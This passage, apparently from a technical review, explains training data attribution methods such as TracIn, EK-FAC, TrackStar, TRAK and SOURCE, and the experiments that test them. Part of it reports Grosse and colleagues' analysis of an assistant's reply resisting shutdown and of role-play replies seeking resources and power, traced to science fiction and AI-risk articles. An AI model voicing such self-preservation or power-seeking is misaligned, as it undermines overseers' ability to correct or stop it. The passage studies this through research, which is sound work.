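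| Training time | Factor, curvature 10 | Factor, curvature 0.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.010 | +0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.100 | +0.01 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.95 | −0.38 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 6.3 | −3.1 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 10.0 | −4.9 |

The score changes sign at a training time of about 0.16. By then the benefit in the steep direction has almost stopped growing, because training on the other data keeps undoing it, while the harm in the flat direction keeps growing. Gradient similarity therefore suits short training, and influence functions suit training that has converged. Whether a training time is short depends on the curvature. A training time of 1 is long for the steep direction but short for the flat one, and a real network has directions of both kinds.

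Damping roughly imitates stopping training early. Bae and colleagues note that the factor in the same formula behaves much like 1/(*σ* + 1/*t*), which is the inverse curvature with damping 1/*t*. At a training time of 1, the damped formula gives −0.36 in the example, compared with −0.38 from the exact factor.

Experiments support this account. Bae and colleagues trained two networks for only three passes through data with corrupted labels or target values. TracIn predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did, but influence functions had done better on the same tasks when the models were closer to convergence. Bae and colleagues' own method, SOURCE, which builds on the formula above, was more accurate than either. They also tested Hydra, which follows the training run but treats all curvature as zero, and concluded that approximating the curvature well is important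 for accuracy.

Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained finished models further with individual examples left out, averaging over 100 seeds. The dot product of gradients at the final checkpoint was usually among the most accurate methods at first, but it became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions held steady or improved, but never matched the dot product's best accuracy. The theory explains the dot product's decline but not why influence functions stayed less accurate throughout. Crude curvature approximations or too little further training may be the cause.

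Some researchers omit the curvature correction on the grounds that they need only a ranking. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces safety problems in language models to training documents, gives this reason. But curvature can change the order of the scores as well as their size. If the two-parameter model has a second training example with gradient (0, −0.1), its dot product with the query is 0.05, so gradient similarity ranks it below the first example, which scores 0.5. With inverse curvature, the second example scores +0.5 and the first −4.9, which reverses the order.

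### Optimisers and accumulated error

The derivations so far assume plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers keep running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divide the first by the square root of the second to set the step. A gradient of a given size therefore moves a parameter less if that parameter's gradients are usually large.

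In the two-parameter example, suppose recent gradients were typically of size 2 in the first direction and 0.2 in the second. Dividing by these turns the training gradient (1, 1) into (0.5, 5), and the dot product with the query becomes 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so the choice of optimiser alone has changed the sign. This is still a simplification, because the running averages spread an example's effect over later steps, and removing the example also changes the averages.

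Garima and colleagues noted that other optimisers would need a different derivation, but expected the checkpoint formula to keep its form. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the optimiser matters in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, using a faster version of Hara and colleagues' formula. For the correct answers, they skipped an example at one step, replayed the rest of the run unchanged and recorded the effect on test losses. They divided the errors into three kinds:

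- **Configuration errors**, where the formula doesn't match the actual training procedure. The optimiser was the main cause.
- **Algorithm errors**, which come from approximating the effect of removal with a straight line.
- **System errors**, such as rounding and randomness in the hardware. These were small.

To correct the first kind, they derived a new formula that tracks changes in the parameters and in both of AdamW's running averages. Its main calculation needs about three times as much memory and computation. The table shows some of the rank correlations with the measured effects, for models trained with AdamW.

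| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
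| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

For the two language models, the formula that matched the optimiser raised the correlation by 74% to 111% in every configuration. The convolutional network at the higher learning rate had the largest relative gain, but its correlation stayed close to zero. When the MNIST networks were trained with plain SGD instead, the original formula was more accurate, so the gains come from matching the formula to the optimiser.

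Most of the remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left after the model uses the example. Near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. Deng, Hu and colleagues also derived an error estimate that requires no retraining, and it had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error.

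Ignoring the training steps that come after an example is used gives the wrong answer about its effect on the finished model, but estimating how those steps change the effect adds error at each one. When Deng, Hu and colleagues used the scores to choose data during training, looking a limited number of steps ahead worked at least as well as using the whole run. On MNIST, the best number of steps to look ahead rose from 5 to 25 as the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001.

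They tested TracIn itself only for choosing the Llama model's fine-tuning data, where it gave the worst results of the four methods in all eight comparisons. After full fine-tuning on half the data, the model's test perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 2.15 when that half was selected using TracIn and 1.96 when it was selected in the same way using the AdamW formula.

### Similar representations and similar formats

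Another approach compares the network's internal representations of the training example and the query, usually the outputs of its last hidden layer. It takes even less compute because it requires no gradients. Bae and colleagues object that it has no connection to the counterfactual and can't identify harmful examples.

A formula that Garima and colleagues use to speed up TracIn shows what is missing. For a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights to get *y*, the dot product of two examples' gradients with respect to those weights is

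*(x · x′) × (∇L(y) · ∇L(y′))*.

For a single layer, gradient similarity is the product of the similarity of the layer's inputs and the similarity of the loss gradients with respect to its outputs. Representation similarity uses only the first factor, so it treats two photographs with almost the same representation but different labels as a close match, even though training on one may worsen the prediction for the other. Gradient similarity can detect this. For an ImageNet photograph of a church, the training examples that TracIn scored as most harmful included castles.

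But high gradient similarity doesn't mean that two examples have related content. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* by putting the questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data. Across eight language models, gradients from different benchmarks with the same type of answer had an average cosine of about 0.4, after correction for noise, while gradients from the same benchmark with different types of answer had a cosine of about 0.

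The same bias appeared in data chosen by LESS, which selects fine-tuning examples by the cosine similarity of their gradients to those of a target task. For a multiple-choice target, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the original pool.

These scores may still be correct as estimates of influence, since training a model to answer with a single letter probably does help it on other multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues accept that matching the format often improves benchmark results. Their finding is evidence against treating the top-ranked examples as the source of a model's knowledge or reasoning. It applies directly only to fine-tuning examples, because they didn't test the gradients of pretraining documents.

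### Whether TracIn is free of theory

TracIn counts as an empirical method because it doesn't invert a curvature matrix, but it still has a theoretical basis, which combines an exact accounting identity with a first-order approximation. It assumes that training uses small steps and plain gradient descent, while influence functions assume that training ends at a well-behaved minimum. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the ideal version of TracIn well motivated but its assumption of single-example batches and plain gradient descent unrealistic.

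TracIn doesn't need to assume that the Hessian is the identity matrix, although the *dattri* benchmark describes it as doing so. Bae and colleagues' factor shows that gradient similarity is accurate for short enough training, whatever the curvature. The parts of TracIn without a derivation are the practical choices of which checkpoints and layers to use and whether to normalise.

The quantity TracIn is designed to approximate also differs from the leave-one-out effect. Like Shapley values, TracIn gives credit to each of two duplicates. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it means that a high score doesn't imply that removing the example would change the model's output.

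## Influence functions on large language models with EK-FAC

Gradient similarity appeals to people who study language models partly because using the inverse Hessian looks impractical. The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is too large to store, and solvers such as LiSSA, which avoid building it, have to start again for every query. In 2022, Schioppa and colleagues used Arnoldi iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian, to find the directions with the largest curvature. They then inverted the Hessian in those directions only. This worked on image models with 300 million parameters, the largest to which anyone had applied influence functions before Grosse and colleagues. A likely weakness is that the method leaves out flat directions, to which an inverse Hessian gives the most weight.

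In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) to estimate influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC approximates the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian with a simpler matrix, whose inverse can be computed once and reused for every query. Its predecessor, K-FAC, dates from 2015 and was designed to speed up training.

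### How the approximation works

Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. It has a million weights, so its own part of the curvature matrix measures a million by a million. EK-FAC handles it as follows:

1. Ignore interactions between weights in different layers. The curvature matrix then splits into one block per layer.
2. Write the block in terms of the layer's inputs and outputs. The gradient for a weight is the input that feeds it times the gradient at the output it feeds. If *a* lists the inputs and *s* the output gradients, the block is the average over examples of *(aaᵀ) ⊗ (ssᵀ)*. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, in which every entry of the first matrix multiplies a full copy of the second.
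3. Replace the average of these products with the product of two averages, *A ⊗ S*. Here *A* is the average of *aaᵀ* and *S* the average of *ssᵀ*, each a thousand-by-thousand matrix. This step would be exact if inputs and output gradients were independent.
4. Compute the eigenvectors of *A* and *S*, the directions in which each matrix stretches a vector without turning it. Pairing the 1,000 from *A* with the 1,000 from *S* gives a million directions for the layer's weights.
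5. Measure the average squared gradient along each of the million directions, and treat it as the curvature there. K-FAC uses the product of the two eigenvalues instead, so this step is the "eigenvalue correction".
6. Add damping to each of the million curvatures. Grosse and colleagues used a tenth of the layer's average curvature.
7. To multiply a gradient by the inverse, express it in the new directions, divide each component by its damped curvature, and convert the result back.

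For a layer with a million weights, the full block would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC stores two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of eigenvectors and a million curvatures, for a total of three million numbers, or three times the size of the layer. The work of inverting or decomposing a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so the two small matrices take about 500 million times less work than the full block.

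A layer with a single weight illustrates the correction in step 5. Suppose half the examples have an input of 1 and an output gradient of 3, and the other half have 3 and 1. The weight's gradient is their product, which is always 3, so the true curvature is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 5, by the average squared output gradient, also 5, and gets 25. Averaging the squared weight gradient directly gives the correct value of 9. In a real layer, this corrects the curvature along each direction, but the directions still come from K-FAC's cruder approximation.

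The gradients in these averages use words sampled from the model's predictions instead of the words that actually came next. For a language model, this makes the average of the gradients' outer products equal to the Gauss–Newton Hessian. Using the actual words would give a different matrix with less favourable properties.

Text adds a further complication because a language model uses every weight once per token (a word or piece of a word), so a sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the curvature would be 512 times that for one token if the tokens' contributions were independent, and 512² times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues expected the multiple to vary by direction, with grammar closer to the independent case and topic closer to the identical one. They therefore computed *A* and *S* as if tokens were independent, but used whole-sequence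 gradients in step 5.

Transformers, the standard design for language models, alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLP layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated all other parameters as fixed. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they saved memory by splitting *A* and *S* into two blocks each, which slightly reduced accuracy.

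### Searching the pretraining data

Once the curvature problem was handled, computing the training gradients became the bottleneck. Doing this for every sequence in the pretraining data takes about as much compute as pretraining the model, and a simple implementation would repeat it for every query.

One way around this is to filter the data by text search. Grosse and colleagues used a variant of BM25 to pick the 10,000 sequences that shared the most informative tokens with the query, and computed influence only for those. But the filter removes texts that affect the query without sharing its words, and these would be the most interesting to find.

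The other way is query batching. A training gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one pass through the data can serve many queries if their gradients (already multiplied by the inverse curvature) fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues compressed each query gradient to a matrix of rank 32, which for the thousand-by-thousand layer means storing 64,000 numbers instead of a million. They could then hold the gradients for hundreds of queries in memory, with little change in the scores.

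*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* estimates that, for most queries, an unfiltered scan of about 5 million sequences would find as many highly influential texts as its TF-IDF filter did. The paper's unfiltered scans covered at least 10 million sequences. This is still a small part of the pretraining data, so more influential texts probably exist.

### Agreement with the PBRF

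Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF, the effect of reweighting an example while holding the model near its current state, rather than by retraining models from scratch. On two regression tasks and three small-image datasets, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on each of ten test examples and correlated the estimates with the measured PBRF. They repeated the test on an 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, approximating the PBRF with a long run of ordinary training steps.

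EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did in every task, and took a fraction of the running time when there were several queries. Both correlated with the PBRF better than the plain dot product of gradients did. This comparison favours EK-FAC and LiSSA, though, because the influence formula they estimate is by construction an approximation to the PBRF, whereas the dot product approximates the effect of brief training.

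Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a narrower test in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*. They trained a language model with about 1.6 million parameters, computed influence scores with conjugate gradients, and treated those scores as correct. The table shows how well other methods reproduced the resulting ranking of 500 training passages, averaged over ten test passages.

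| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradients |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC, MLP and attention layers | 0.61 |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.52 |
| LiSSA | 0.52 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.22 |
| Arnoldi iteration | 0.07 |
| TRAK | 0.01 |

This measures only how well each method solves the influence equation, which is one step further from retraining than the PBRF. TRAK's score means little here because TRAK averages over several models trained on different subsets and isn't designed to reproduce the influence formula for one model. Arnoldi iteration's low score is stronger evidence against it, because it is designed to solve the same equation. EK-FAC scores highest but still reproduces the ranking only moderately well.

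### Top-ranked texts with and without curvature

In an appendix, Grosse and colleagues compare EK-FAC with plain dot products, which helps show whether the curvature was worth computing. They drew 100,000 pretraining sequences at random, scored them with both methods for the 810-million-parameter model, and compared the highest-scoring sequences from each.

For the shutdown query, EK-FAC's top text was a talk about the 300 Spartans, which shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the model's reply. The dot product's top text was the transcript of a craft tutorial, with no visible connection to the query. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using", which the model completes with "the Consumer Price Index", EK-FAC's top text was an article on US pensions, which states that the index measures inflation. The dot product's top text was a glossary of terms for damaged cars. For this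 query, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 texts contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 of the dot product's top 50.

The gap is large, but the comparison covers only two queries on the smallest of the four models. It also relies on shared words to judge the lists, and a search engine would win on that criterion without using the model. The dot product was also in its weakest form, with one checkpoint and no normalisation. Grosse and colleagues did not test whether scaling the gradients to unit length, which takes far less computation than estimating curvature, would have narrowed the gap.

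### What the influential texts had in common

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. None had been fine-tuned, and all were smaller than the assistant that wrote the shutdown reply. The results are therefore better evidence of which texts enabled a pretrained model to produce such a reply than of why the finished assistant produced it.

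The influence on a completion was made up of many small contributions from training texts. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a text in the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, no text scored above 1 for any of the eight queries analysed in detail, and scores above 0.1 (a 10.5% rise in probability) were rare. Scores were also very uneven. The top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence in the 22-billion-parameter model, and the highest scores roughly followed a power law for most queries.

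They conclude that the replies drew on a great many texts and were not near-copies of a few. They checked this with six famous quotations that the model could complete, and the top texts always contained the quotation. But the scores are a poor guide to memorisation. The top text for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, while the top text for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, presumably because the model had learned that line so thoroughly that another copy would hardly help. Every individual text can therefore score low even when the model has memorised a passage from many copies, so the texts have to be read to tell whether this has happened.

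**More abstract connections in larger models.** For the smallest model, all of the top 20 texts for the shutdown query shared short strings of words with it but otherwise had little to do with it. One was about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top texts had few words in common with the query but shared a theme of survival. Besides the scene with the spaceship's computer, they included a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

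Other queries followed the same pattern. For a query in which the assistant described Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada and Nickelback as the official government band, the 50 most influential texts for the smallest model all contained words such as "Nickelback", while those for the largest model were political satire, fake news and parodies. For an arithmetic problem about hair clips, the smallest model's list included a legal document about clips in a lift, while the largest model's top text worked through trigonometry problems. Larger models also showed more influence across languages. English texts that influenced the shutdown query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

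These examples look more relevant than the raw rankings do. Texts whose influence came from only a handful of tokens often seemed irrelevant, so Grosse and colleagues usually left them out. They don't know whether such texts are errors of the method or real influences. However, crowdworkers who read the top texts for seven queries found most of them relevant.

EK-FAC treats layers separately, so each influence score is a sum of contributions from individual layers. On average, these contributions were spread evenly through the network. But when Grosse and colleagues ranked texts using only the middle third of the layers, they got the most abstract matches, while the upper and lower thirds favoured texts that shared words with the query. A method that uses only the last layer, as many earlier ones did, would miss much of this.

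Texts strongly influenced a factual completion only if they mentioned things in the same order as the query. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact and measured how much made-up training sentences influenced the completion "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Rewordings with the name at the end had a strong influence. A sentence that began with the name had much less, and deleting the office from it made no further difference. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone, and the model had learned nothing about the relation between the name and the office. Order also mattered for translation. For an English-to-Mandarin query, one influential text scored 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first, barely more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin on its own.

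They suggest this happens because a model uses its lower layers to process words it has already read and its upper layers to form predictions. Training on a text that starts with the name changes how the lower layers represent that name, which doesn't help the upper layers predict it. This finding is about influence scores, and full training might behave differently. The Gauss–Newton approximation treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters, so it can't capture learning that requires several layers to change together.

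**Role-play.** In two other queries the assistant played a dangerous AI, planning to make as many paperclips as possible in one and saying it wanted resources and power in the other. For both, the most influential texts for the largest model were almost all articles about the risks of powerful AI. Together with the science fiction behind the shutdown reply, this suggests that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions in its training data. Grosse and colleagues call this pattern only weak evidence against real planning, because if a model had learned to plan from a huge number of texts, each would have too little influence to reach the top of the list.

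### Storing gradients for later queries

With query batching, any new queries after the scan require computing all the training gradients again. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) describes LoGra, which avoids this by compressing the training gradients and storing them for all later queries. The aim was to credit or pay the people whose work goes into language models. The paper reports that, in tests that changed the training data, LoGra's accuracy was competitive with that of methods that need more compute. It also scales LoGra to models with billions of parameters.

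LoGra uses the same structure as EK-FAC by compressing a layer's inputs and output gradients before multiplying them together, so it never has to compute the full gradient. In the example layer, reducing the 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs to 32 each shrinks the gradient from a million numbers to 1,024. The curvature matrix for the compressed gradients is also much smaller.

Grosse and colleagues had doubted that such compression would work. Multiplying by the inverse curvature makes most directions about equally important, which leaves no small set of directions that captures most of the information. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, put this to the test at a much larger scale. Their method, TrackStar, searches all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) that an 8-billion-parameter model saw in pretraining.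 It computes a short description of each passage and each query in four steps:

1. Divide the gradient for each parameter by its typical size, which the optimiser has already estimated during training.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection, using the same two-sided method as LoGra.
3. Multiply by *R* to the power −½, where *R* is a matrix of average products of compressed gradients that stands in for the Hessian. Since the query and the passage both go through this step, their dot product contains the full inverse of *R*.
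4. Scale the result to unit length.

In symbols, with *V* for the optimiser's estimate of the squared gradient and *P* for the projection,

*G(z) = R^(−½) P (∇L(z) / √V)*,

and the score is the cosine similarity of *G(z)* and *G(q)*.

Two of these choices depart from the influence formula. Normalising to unit length favours passages that change the query's loss a lot relative to their effect on the loss overall. *R* mixes gradients from the training data with gradients from the queries, and gives the queries at least 90% of the weight. This reduces the effect of whatever all the queries have in common, such as a shared sentence template.

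Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model was infeasible, so Chang and colleagues measured influence with what they call a tail-patch. They trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much more likely the model became to state the queried fact. The table gives the average rise, in percentage points, for the top ten passages over 5,415 factual queries. One column is for a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and the other is for a search of the full pretraining data.

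| Ranking method | Wikipedia sentences | Full pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.35 | – |
| Dot product with optimiser correction | – | 0.04 |
| Unit length only | 0.65 | – |
| Unit length and optimiser correction | 0.71 | 1.95 |
| Unit length and *R* (equivalent to LoGra) | 0.85 | – |
| Unit length, optimiser correction and *R* | 0.87 | – |
| TrackStar (with the mixed *R*) | 0.90 | 2.11 |
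| BM25 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement. On the full pretraining data it raised the score from 0.04 to 1.95, and adding *R* contributed only another 0.16. These results suggest that much of what EK-FAC gained over plain dot products on the inflation query might have been available with less computation. They don't show that curvature is useless, because the optimiser correction is itself a crude curvature estimate, equivalent to keeping only the diagonal of the Gauss–Newton matrix.

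The failure of the unnormalised dot product is odd, because it is supposed to predict the effect of a single training step, and a tail-patch is a single training step. Chang and colleagues infer that normalisation and the mixed *R* remove noise from the scores. Without normalisation, long irrelevant passages with large gradients often ranked highest. The errors from random projection also grow with the size of a gradient, which may partly explain the failure.

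The doubts about compression were partly justified, since TrackStar's results kept improving as the compressed gradients got longer, and for the largest model they had not levelled off at 65,536 numbers. As in Grosse and colleagues' study, the relation between queries and influential texts was easier to see in better models. With more parameters and more training, the top passages more often stated the fact in question. BM25 still found such passages more reliably, but the passages it found had much less effect on the model than TrackStar's.

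### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data

People mostly use fine-tuned models, which have had a second round of training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters, so pretraining data can affect the final model only through that starting point. The ordinary influence formula covers only one round of training.

Bao and colleagues extend the formula by assuming that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty on moving away from the pretrained parameters, *(α/2)‖θ − θₚ‖²*. If one more copy of a pretraining text shifts the pretrained parameters by a small amount *Δ*, the fine-tuned parameters shift by

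*α(H_f + αI)⁻¹Δ*,

where *H_f* is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. In a direction with fine-tuning curvature *h*, the share of the shift that survives is *α/(h + α)*. With *α* = 1 and *h* = 3, a quarter survives. In a flat direction, where the fine-tuning data has no bearing, the whole shift does. Since *Δ* itself depends on the inverse Hessian from pretraining, the final score for a text *z*, leaving out its sign and the constant *α*, is

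*∇f(θ_f)ᵀ (H_f + αI)⁻¹ Hₚ⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₚ)*.

Bao and colleagues approximate both inverses with EK-FAC.

Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. To defend the assumption, they compared two pairs of models before and after fine-tuning, and found that the parameters moved by no more than 8% of their original size. The penalty would have added less than 0.02 to the final loss for either pair. These results show that the models stayed close to where they started, but not that they reached a minimum of the penalised loss, which the derivation requires.

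The results also depended heavily on damping. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the two-stage formula was better than the ordinary formula and gradient similarity at finding sentences that stated a fact. With damping of 10⁻⁴, all three performed about equally. One would expect this when the damping is much larger than the curvature, because the formula then reduces to gradient similarity but takes much more computation.

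In a demonstration, Bao and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter assistant where fortune cookies came from, and it answered China. The most influential Wikipedia article said that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made something very similar in the nineteenth century. The article is on topic but contradicts the answer. Its relevance is also weak evidence for the method, because the team had first narrowed the candidates to texts similar in meaning to the query.

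### Reasoning and factual recall

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest application of EK-FAC after Grosse and colleagues' own, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wanted to know whether a model that solves a maths problem is retrieving an answer it has seen or applying a method it has learned. They took two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations.

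Ruis and colleagues first tested EK-FAC by retraining on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, removed the 300 passages that each method ranked highest, and fine-tuned it again with five seeds. Perplexity was 23.05 after removing EK-FAC's choices, 22.45 after removing those of a single-checkpoint version of TracIn, and 22.15 after removing random passages. On two question-answering tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, EK-FAC's advantage over TracIn was smaller and less consistent. Ruis and colleagues point out that they fine-tuned that model for only one pass through the data, and that curvature matters more in longer training. Like Grosse and colleagues, they compared EK-FAC with unnormalised gradients.

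In the main study, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, they contained the answer in only two cases for the smaller model, both with the steps spread over separate documents, and in none for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search found documents outside the top 500 that contained the answer to an intermediate step, so the low counts were not due to answers missing from the sample.

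The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included one that gave the formula for a slope or implemented it in code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas the scores for different factual questions were mostly unrelated. Some of the correlation between slope questions seems to come from the shared format of the answers. But questions that looked similar and needed no reasoning mostly didn't show it, so Ruis and colleagues attribute most of it to a shared procedure.

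Ruis and colleagues also found that individual documents had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. They take this as a sign that the models generalise from a broad set of documents when reasoning. They acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on rare documents, which a sample of only 5 million could easily have missed. They think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since the documents they found were so relevant.

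The approximations add further uncertainty. The scores cover only the MLP layers, while other research has located some forms of reasoning in the attention layers. They also combine query gradients from the fine-tuned models with document gradients and curvature from the pretrained ones, which amounts to replacing the fine-tuning curvature in Bao and colleagues' formula with the identity matrix. On a small model, compressing the query gradients and splitting the curvature matrices into four blocks gave scores that correlated at 0.93 with those from full EK-FAC. This supports those two shortcuts, but it doesn't test the omission of attention or of fine-tuning.

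## Head-to-head tests against retrained models

Most of the evidence for EK-FAC on large language models comes from reading the texts it ranks highest. Retraining on altered data is a stricter test, but it is practical only for small models and short fine-tuning runs. In these settings, researchers have compared EK-FAC and TracIn with datamodels and the newer methods TRAK, SOURCE and MAGIC. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data.

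### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to approach the accuracy of datamodels without training tens of thousands of models. It reduces a neural network to logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good approximate formula for the effect of a deletion:

1. Measure a classifier's output as *f = log(p/(1 − p))*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct class. The usual loss, *−log p*, then equals *log(1 + exp(−f))*, which is the loss of a logistic regression.
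2. Replace *f* with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters. The network becomes a logistic regression whose input features are each example's gradient, *∇f*.
3. Compress each gradient by random projection to a list *φ* of several thousand numbers.
4. Apply a simplified Newton step for deleting one example. If the rows of *Φ* are the compressed gradients of the training examples, the score of example *i* for query *q* is *φ(q)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ)*.
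5. Repeat with several models, each trained on a different random half of the data, and average the results.
6. Optionally, move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the small ones to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 2, 0.3 and −0.9 become 1.5, 0 and −0.4.

For a single model, this estimator is close to an influence function. *ΦᵀΦ* replaces the Hessian, and 1 − *pᵢ* is large for examples that the model fits badly. Park and colleagues point out that the Gauss–Newton version of the influence formula gives the same estimator. The full Newton step also contains the leverage factor that Rubinstein and Hopkins restored, but Park and colleagues dropped it because it barely changed the results.

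TRAK's averaging step imitates datamodels, whose coefficients reflect an example's average effect over random subsets of the training data. TRAK estimates that average from a formula and a few dozen models, whereas a datamodel estimates it from the outputs of many more models.

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on CIFAR-10, a two-class version of it, ImageNet and the language task QNLI. For each, they trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data. TRAK achieved an LDS comparable to that of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. TracIn, representation similarity and influence functions scored far lower. In one CIFAR-10 configuration with 100 models, TRAK scored 0.355. Noise in the retrained models explains part of the gap between this score and 1. If the noise ratio that Vary and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10 applies here, the score without noise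 would have been about 0.46.

This comparison tested a weak version of influence functions. Park and colleagues used only the last layer's gradients because the LiSSA solver diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. They didn't test EK-FAC, which covers many layers.

TRAK also did well when the removals targeted particular queries. With 100 models, it found training images whose removal flips a CIFAR-10 prediction about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models. Park and colleagues also trained CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, they removed the 400 training pairs that a method ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained ten times. Removing TRAK's choices lowered the similarity between the image and its caption by 0.36 on a normalised scale. Removing the most similar training pairs lowered it by 0.11, and removing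 TracIn's choices had no significant effect.

TRAK and datamodels disagree considerably about individual training examples. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between TRAK's scores and the non-zero datamodel coefficients was 0.26. The corresponding correlation was about zero for TracIn and influence functions. Two methods can therefore predict the effects of random removals about equally well but identify quite different examples as influential.

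### SOURCE

TRAK and EK-FAC normally use only the end of a training run. SOURCE also uses earlier checkpoints, to estimate how later training changed each example's effect. The method, which Bae, Lin and colleagues describe in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, divides training into a few segments, such as early, middle and late, and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each.

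In a direction with curvature *σ*, the effect an example has during a segment with training time *t* is therefore scaled by the factor already given for a whole run, *(1 − exp(−σt))/σ*. Only a share *exp(−σt)* of any earlier change survives the segment. An example's total effect is the sum of the movements from each segment, each multiplied by the survival shares of all later segments. With the curvatures of 10 and 0.1 from the earlier two-direction example, a later segment with a training time of 1 erases almost all of an earlier change in the steep direction but leaves about 90% of it in the flat one.

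With a single segment, SOURCE is roughly the influence formula with damping 1/*t*. Using several segments makes it possible to attribute a model's behaviour to one stage of its training, such as training on the first of two data sets.

Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with TracIn, TRAK, EK-FAC and representation similarity on regression, image and text tasks. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task when each method used a single training run, and on every task except CIFAR-10 when each method averaged over ten models. It was also better at picking training examples whose removal made a retrained model misclassify a test image.

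SOURCE had its largest lead on models trained for only three passes through the data and on models trained in two stages, neither of which the influence formula is designed for. For the two-stage models, Bae and colleagues had to pool the two data sets before applying TRAK and EK-FAC, so those results are weak evidence of how the methods compare in ordinary training.

SOURCE and EK-FAC used the same approximation to the curvature, which suggests that the difference in their results comes from SOURCE following the training run. But the damping also differed. Bae and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁸ for EK-FAC to match TRAK, which uses none. For their fully trained network on clothing images, SOURCE's formula implies damping of about 0.002 over the whole run. Ordinary influence functions might therefore have come closer to SOURCE with better damping.

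### MAGIC and smooth training

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid approximating the curvature altogether. MAGIC computes the exact metagradient, which is the derivative of the query's output with respect to the weight of every training example, taken through the entire training run. An algorithm called REPLAY does the calculation by working backwards:

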